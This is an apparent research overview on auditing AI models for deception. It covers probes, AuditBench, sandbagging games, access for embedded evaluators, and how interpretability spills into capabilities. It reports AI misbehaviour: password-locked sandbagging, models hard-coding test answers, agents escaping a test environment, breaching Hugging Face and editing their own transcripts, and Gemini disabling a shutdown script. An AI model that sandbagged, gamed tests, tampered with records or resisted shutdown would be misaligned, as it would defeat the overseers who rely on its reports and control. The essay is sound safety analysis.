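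When a more capable model makes a better reader, audits benefit from capabilities research. Readers can also benefit capabilities research, because people use them for other tasks. Pepper and colleagues' adapters, for example, also labeled SAE features. When a model wrote text to match these labels, the text activated the right feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written to match the labels used in training. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes another method, which fine-tunes a language model to label features. Both methods label a feature from its direction alone, without example passages. They could help an auditor look for signs of deception, and they would be just as useful to a developer choosing training data.

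## Detectors and audits that need little of this infrastructure

Linear probes and black-box audits don't use SAEs, attribution graphs or activation readers. Tests of these methods are therefore evidence against the objection to deception audits, which assumes that auditors need those tools. One team in Anthropic's auditing game also found the hidden objective without an SAE, but a single success is weaker evidence.

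### A lie detector made from about 200 facts

A linear probe turns an activation *h* into an estimated probability that the model is lying:

*P*(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also tests a version that needs no fitting, in which *w* is the average activation on deceptive text minus the average on truthful text.

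Choosing the examples is the difficult part of training a probe. Much later work starts from a recipe that Apollo Research published in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. It uses a small set of simple facts, about 200 in the 2026 paper's version. Each fact appears twice in the same words, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers supply the statements themselves and leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. Because only the instruction differs, the probe should learn to recognise an intention to deceive, whatever the topic.

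Training a probe this way takes a few hundred short passages and logistic regression, a textbook method. Using it takes even less computation. The model has already computed the activations while writing its answer, so the probe adds one dot product per response, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies*. Training an SAE takes vastly more computing power than training a probe.

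In Apollo's early results, its probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. Apollo also reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the alarm threshold by pooling the scores of individual tokens, whereas the published method first averages the scores within each response. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in Apollo's role-playing scenarios.

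### Probes on unfamiliar lies

A probe can do much worse on kinds of lies that its training examples did not cover. Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model is pressured to misstate facts it knows, its AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

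Missing information in the activations does not explain this. Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten, although some of that accuracy may come from quirks of the dataset. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results.

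One recommendation is for organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each. This is practical for a company monitoring a financial assistant for concealed trades, for example, but much less so in a hidden-objective audit, where the target is unknown.

A high AUROC can also mislead. Al Zami and colleagues studied a set of lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. One probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on this set, yet flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold. Even the AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because a simple check for whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without reading any activations. The check scores well because most of the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't.

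To remove this clue, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Some were lies and some were true. They had built several detectors by asking the model to play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between the average activations. On the identical replies, the three main detectors did no better than the best random directions. Another direction, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, scored 0.793, above the random range's upper end of 0.733. It also worked on Mistral, worked only narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the researchers had few lies to test.

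An auditor has to choose a threshold, and probes are weakest at this step. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on four models with thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar problem for AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 runs, 100 of which contain a falsification, and the 1% figures apply to whole runs. The probe would flag about 19 deceptive runs and 99 honest ones. The auditor would have far less to read but would miss about 81 deceptive runs.

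The *AgentDecept* probe checked a Gemini agent without access to its internals. The researchers replayed the agent's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and read that model's activations. Outsiders can therefore use this method, but it can't detect anything that Gemini represented internally but left no trace of in the transcript.

Some changes, such as a change of language, affect probes less. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect score. However, the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers had instructed them to lie.

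### Models trained to lie

Hidden-objective audits are mainly meant to catch models that learned during training to deceive. Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing model organisms are poor tests of this kind of deception, because a model fine-tuned to deny a habit may learn to give the denial without believing that it has the habit. A lie detector would then have no contrary belief to find.

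The researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One writes in its reasoning that the user is female, then denies knowing the user's gender in its answer. The researchers also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, such as whether a model chose feminine word forms for the speaker when translating a sentence into French. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on its assigned belief in 78% of such cases.

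The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies requested in a prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

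A language model that read the transcript, including the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Apollo's probe was still at chance when Cooney and colleagues only prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, so training does not explain its failure. It seems unable to recognise that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training did weaken that probe's signal.

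They distinguish two uses for lie detectors. A moderately accurate detector can give an auditor leads to investigate by other means, and they think current methods may be good enough for that. A safety argument may need much more, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, and they conclude that no current detector can support such a claim.

### Whether SAEs make better lie detectors

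If probes do poorly on kinds of lies they weren't trained on because they learn superficial clues, an SAE might help by separating deception from everything else in the activation. Moustafa and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 27B. They trained one set of probes on activations and another on the 131,072 features of a public SAE, using the same examples and layer. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on new kinds of lies, followed by the scores of probes trained on the kind of lie being tested.

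| Kind of lie | Activations, new kind | SAE features, new kind | Activations, same kind | SAE features, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, as part of a game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

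The SAE preserved most of the useful information but did not make it easier to find. The experiment covered only one layer and included no significance tests for small differences. Still, the result agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' findings on other classification tasks.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had more success with principal component analysis, an older statistical technique. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. To choose what the probe could use, they found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the examples at either extreme, described the contrast between them, and rated how well that contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. They then trained a probe on the 19 directions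 with the best ratings. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on an insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

This method needs no SAE but keeps the labelling step, so an audit that uses it still relies on one piece of shared infrastructure.

An auditor may still want an SAE to check what a probe is detecting, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their truth probe, even if the probe doesn't need one to flag deception.

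### AuditBench

All of these detectors judge a statement that someone has already chosen. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of finding an unknown behaviour. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or praising only users who seem to work at Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. This made four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

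The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers compared this default with 12 configurations that each added one tool, and ran each configuration, including the default, 16 times on every model. At the end of a run, the agent made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour, although a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was correct.

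| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one basic sampling tool: prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

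In text completion, the agent gives the audited model raw text to continue, without the formatting that prompts it to reply as an assistant. In user sampling, the audited model writes the user's messages. The scaffolded tools add a second language model, which writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, collects the audited model's outputs and returns them all to the agent. The sampling techniques are the same with and without scaffolding, so the improvement of more than 15 percentage points came from using them widely and systematically.

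None of the white-box tools matched the scaffolded ones. The agent's five white-box tools were steering towards honesty, another form of steering, activation oracles, SAEs and the logit lens (a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens). SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

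For one behaviour, an SAE helped an auditing agent, but black-box tools helped it more. Models with the "Anti-AI Regulation" behaviour express scepticism when a user discusses specific AI legislation. Among models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With an SAE, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

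However, black-box tools worked much better on some models than on others. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a text. On models trained with conversations and the stronger method against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore depends heavily on how many of the 56 models were trained on documents.

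The AuditBench comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs. The SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not apply it to a suspicious answer, while the scaffolded tools let the agent give a hint about what to try next. In the omelette experiment, researchers learned something from the SAE by examining the exact response that puzzled them. An SAE tool that accepted any text might do better.

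### Finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence when no agent was involved. Some tools that passed this test did not help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where basic text completion was available, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. When the agent had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and followed leads from the transcripts instead of exploring for itself.

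Agents can also fail to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE identified a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Black-box evidence led to similar mistakes. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

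A low score in AuditBench can therefore reflect a weak tool or a weak agent using it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a more capable agent might get more from the same list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow the gap. If they are right, general progress in AI, which developers would pursue anyway, would improve audits even if nobody improved the SAEs.

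### Where black-box access fails

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure of black-box auditing. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, which scored below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained them.

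In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It relied mainly on black-box evidence and classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The probes correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the team did not know how much to trust them.

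In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models, which revealed the sandbagger it had missed. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers for now, but warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons.

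This game shows that black-box access can be insufficient, but not that auditors need heavy interpretability tools. The most useful extra was permission to fine-tune the model, which AI developers already do routinely. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that SAEs would have let the blue team win.

Behaviours that appear only in rare situations are hard to detect for similar reasons. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box auditors could not detect a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless they already knew who the politician was. However, a language model that read samples of the training data did flag the suspicious examples.

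AuditBench has a related limitation. It deliberately gives each model one narrow behaviour, and it acknowledges that this may make the models easier to audit than ones whose problems develop gradually during ordinary training. This might help interpretability tools as much as black-box tools, so it is unclear which tools' performance would drop more in a realistic audit.

Audits that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie, the language model that judged the transcripts scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which reasons in writing, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests how much worse the judge may do if written reasoning stops being informative. Cooney and colleagues warn that this could happen as models become more capable, particularly if they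 gain more control over what they write. Auditors would then have to rely more on activations, and current probes do badly on models trained to lie, so part of the case for heavier interpretability tools is that auditors may need an alternative by then.

### What auditors can already do without

Auditors can monitor for a known kind of lie with a probe, without an SAE. They need good examples of that lie, a threshold tested on realistic data, and someone to check the alarms. For an unknown behaviour, it is sensible to start with a language model that has scaffolded black-box tools, and to search the training data if the developer allows it. These methods will find many behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation or are described in the training data. For a dangerous ability that a model may be hiding, a little fine-tuning is a better choice than any general-purpose interpretability tool.

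General-purpose interpretability tools are harder to do without when a model's outputs look harmless, its training data is unavailable and nobody knows what to look for. Natural language autoencoders are the best-supported option in that case, because they helped agents win Anthropic's auditing game without the training data. Auditors who want to establish why a model behaved as it did also need a way to change its internals. Unlike a probe alone, SAE features and attribution graphs can suggest which changes to try.

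No tool yet lets auditors reliably tell a sandbagging model from a harmless one that improves with training, or show with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal. Better SAEs or activation readers might eventually allow both, but that possibility is a weaker reason to call them necessary than a record of audits that failed without them.

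## Frontier access, skilled people and funding

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers could download or had trained themselves. To audit a company's newest model, an auditor also needs the company's permission, people who know how to examine a model of that size, and money. Meeting these needs could also add to capability spillover, for example if an auditor learns how a company trains its models and takes that knowledge to a rival.

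### What each kind of access allows

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable machines. An auditor with the weights can record activations, change them, and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning was the most useful extra in the sandbagging game. A company could instead keep the weights and only let the auditor read activations. The auditor could then train a probe or an SAE, but not the usual kind of natural language autoencoder (NLA), which requires copies of the model.

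Sometimes an auditor also needs to change activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this one pair of prompts, so the audit needed access to activations but not a dictionary of features.

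Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. An auditor can compare them to find out when a behaviour first appeared, and can use them to test models that are never released to the public. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) says the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production.

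Training data can reveal the cause of a behaviour, as the invented documents did in Anthropic's auditing game. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the data includes transcripts of the model's own attempts at tasks. Nanda and colleagues read such transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested, as well as odd outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". An outsider with only the finished model could not have read these transcripts.

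More access does not always improve an investigation, though. Nanda and colleagues also studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They work for the model's owner, but they found that white-box methods required a lot of resources on a model that large, so they started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Anyone who could prompt the model and see its reasoning could have done the same.

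### Why auditors need new tools for each model

An SAE or activation reader is fitted to one model's activations, and another model may arrange the same information differently. The toy SAE described earlier had a "false statement" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose an activation contains twice that feature, or (1.2, 1.6, 0). Its dot product with the direction is

1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0

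Now suppose a second model is identical except that the first and third numbers in every activation have changed places, and its weights have changed to match. It gives exactly the same answers, but the activation is now (0, 1.6, 1.2), and the old direction gives

0 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28

With only three numbers, the detector is merely inaccurate. Two separately trained models can differ in thousands of numbers at once, and their activations may not even have the same length, so a direction from one usually means nothing in the other.

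A newly trained model usually needs new tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained separate NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A fine-tuned model differs much less from the original, so auditors could reuse the original's activation oracles and NLAs on fine-tuned versions.

A company that obtained a rival's SAE or NLA could learn little from it about its own models' activations. It could still use the features to choose training data, as Swift and Psounis did with Gemma's SAE, because it would transfer the selected texts to its own model rather than the SAE's directions. For most other purposes, the training code and know-how are the useful things to copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their code, so the know-how may now be scarcer.

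### Auditors inside and outside the company

Giving a developer's own auditors access to its weights, checkpoints and data creates no spillover by itself, because the company's capabilities researchers can already use them whether or not anyone looks for deception. Spillover can come from the audit's methods and findings, which may be useful to those researchers.

Outside auditors usually have much less to work with. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found that they had made small changes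 to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Henry blames the lack of access to the model's internals, and points out that the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report. But he also cites Nanda and colleagues' warning that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps, so the investigators might have learned little from activations even with access to them.

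OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plans for each. The table combines these plans with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

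| Assessor | What it will examine | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, training transcripts, monitoring records |
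| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

Transluce states that this is not employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, within agreed limits, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent it from reaching a conclusion.

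Only the plan for Goodfire focuses on model internals. The other three plans can reveal a great deal about deception through outputs, transcripts and records, and they mostly need information that only the developer has, rather than interpretability tools. This fits the results of AuditBench and the sandbagging game, where black-box tools and fine-tuning helped auditors more than SAEs did.

These arrangements could let knowledge leave OpenAI. Its announcement lists source code and training data among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Someone who had studied these for four months would know things useful to a competitor. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only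 models. These precautions limit spillover, but some also make the audit less informative to the public.

The risk would be greater if the auditor were a competitor. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to such an arrangement. If they only questioned each other's models, each would learn little more than a determined customer could, but access to checkpoints or training data might show each company how the other had achieved its results.

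Auditors can also pass knowledge to the developer. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire's tasks include debugging training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI says its researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements, but a technique for finding out why a training run went wrong can be useful even when the fault has nothing to do with safety. Goodfire's assessment therefore seems the most likely of the four to improve OpenAI's models.

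### What interpretability engineers learn

To train an SAE for a large model, an engineer has to split the model across many processors, run a lot of text through it, and store the activations in a form the SAE can read quickly. The engineer then trains the SAE and works out what has gone wrong when the loss stops falling or many features never activate. Training an NLA also requires reinforcement learning on a language model. All of this is harder with the largest models. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announces the company's latest funding, links to a separate article about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

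Nearly all of these skills are useful for building better models. Developers need people who can run and train large networks efficiently, and reinforcement learning is one of their main methods for improving models. But frontier companies already employ many such people, and engineers can learn the same skills by working on ordinary products, so an audit team that trains one more person adds little to model development.

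Other skills are more specific to interpretability. Nanda and colleagues list working with a model's internals, explaining its behaviour in depth, testing competing hypotheses, and discovering things nobody thought to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses the experience researchers gain with confounders, factors that can make a wrong explanation look right. An auditor needs this experience to tell a deceptive model from a confused one, and it would also help a developer find out why a new training method worked.

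Two projects that Nanda and colleagues supervised through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, show how these skills can carry over. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a base model with a version of it trained to reason. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work. The base model was decent at reconsidering but poor at judging when to do it. The researchers had the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the base model into reconsidering. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

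The hybrid still needed the trained reasoning model, so it didn't make reasoning cheaper to develop. But it suggests that reasoning training partly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a finding that capabilities researchers might build on.

In the other project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. After several failed attempts, they found they could do this by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. They used this method to prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training, and it could also help a developer whose data contains some other unwanted pattern. Neither project was an audit for deception, so their value for capabilities should be credited to interpretability research in general.

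### Where the researchers go

If many people learned these skills on audits and then left to make models more capable, that would be a drawback of the audits. The field is large enough for this to matter. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But there seem to be no published figures on how many later move to capabilities teams.

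Some researchers have left large developers but continued to work on interpretability. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind, and Cammarata joined Goodfire after working at OpenAI. The company says it has hired from frontier labs. It sells its services to companies that want to design and debug models, so researchers who stay in interpretability can still contribute to capabilities.

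Author lists also offer some evidence about whether researchers stay in interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists its authors' employers as of January 2025. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu were at Anthropic, and all three co-wrote its NLA paper from May 2026. Nanda and Arthur Conmy were at Google DeepMind, and both helped write the team's December 2025 post. So at least these five were still doing interpretability about a year later. But anyone who had moved to a capabilities team would probably have stopped publishing on interpretability, so this method mostly finds the people who stayed. Estimating how many leave would require a record of later jobs for every author, including those who stopped publishing.

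### Two labs change their priorities

Since late 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain models completely.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by progress, including their own, towards complete explanations. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often trying to reduce reconstruction error, and felt they learned little about whether SAEs were useful until they tried them on practical tasks. They now start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable task to stand in for it, such as finding a model organism's hidden goal. They first try prompting, steering, probes and reading the written reasoning, and use more complex methods only if those fail.

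They add that what counts as simple depends on what a researcher already has. They recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who have trained transcoders and can easily make the graphs. This makes it harder to infer from a tool's use that an audit depended on it. An audit may include a tool because a colleague has already built it, even though nobody would have built it for that audit.

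A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Over the past year it has turned to work it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

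Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on deception audits. The first is that models' written reasoning may become less informative, which also worries Cooney and colleagues. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have actually misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

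The two teams differ somewhat on white-box methods. Nanda and colleagues stress how much investigators can learn without them, while Lindsey expects to need them more as models reveal less. Both could be right, since the two posts are a year apart and the models have changed.

Anthropic developed its SAEs and attribution graphs under the older, broader programme, so audits were at most one of several reasons for them. Its current work on monitoring and investigations responds much more directly to the needs of audits. If new tools built for audits also improve capabilities, it will be harder to argue that those improvements would have happened anyway.

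### Who else is paying

AI developers have commercial as well as safety reasons to fund interpretability research. In an information sheet, Anthropic says that interpretability could make AI more reliable for businesses and help heavily regulated industries, such as financial services, to justify decisions made with AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could open those markets to AI developers even if no model ever tried to deceive an auditor or was suspected of it.

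Goodfire has shown that investors will fund interpretability, raising $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investment firm B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. Goodfire plans to use interpretability for what it calls "intentional design", in which developers see what a model is learning, change it precisely during training, and monitor it in use. It reports that it has already halved one model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training. It also sells interpretability as a tool for scientific discovery, and has identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model of gene regulation.

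Goodfire also presents alignment as part of its mission, and its monitors could detect deception. But its customers can want better training and new biomarkers without caring about hidden objectives, and their demand would give Goodfire a reason to keep developing interpretability tools even if audits stopped.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is harder to classify. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered paying more than four times Goodfire's valuation in its funding round. The talks did not lead to a sale. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, and as of late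 November its researchers were to work inside OpenAI as part of the assessment pilot.

The breaches suggest that OpenAI wanted help with investigations, which are close to audits. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, which concerns the general question of how networks represent information. OpenAI may have wanted both, and a developer buying a company does not need to separate them. We also can't tell from the reported price how much OpenAI would have paid for either one alone.

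Without audits, companies would probably still have built SAEs, automatic labels and tools for debugging training, since Alibaba and Goodfire already use them to develop models. It is less clear that they would have built readers such as NLAs, which Anthropic has used mainly to investigate its own models' behaviour. Other companies might have built something similar for debugging, but perhaps later, or with less effort put into checking whether a model was hiding something. Embedded assessments are the least likely to have existed, because a developer that only wanted a better model could hire the experts without letting them publish their findings.

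## Architecture, efficiency and training gains that came from interpretability

The argument that interpretability helps capabilities predates Alibaba's and Goodfire's work. By 2023, critics had pointed to new model architectures whose designers borrowed from research on how language models work internally. Other possible examples are methods for generating text faster and handling longer texts. Interpretability had some influence in most of these cases, but other research usually contributed more, and the researchers seldom used the tools that auditors rely on.

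### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so researchers have long looked for methods that require less computation.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers described a mechanism in transformers called an induction head. If a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later "Tim" again, an induction head predicts "Rice". This takes two layers. Attention in the first copies information about "Tim" to the position of "Rice". In the second, the induction head uses this information to attend from the later "Tim" to "Rice" and copies it as the prediction. The researchers argued that induction heads explain most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

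Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used that argument to improve state space models (SSMs), a cheaper alternative to attention. An SSM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size. If *u* is the current input and *x* is the summary, each step computes a new summary and an output *y*:

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

The computation that state space models (SSMs) need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but they were worse than transformers at modeling language. Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two artificial tests based on the induction research. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and should output "2".

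Existing SSMs did badly, so the researchers designed a layer called H3 with the missing abilities:

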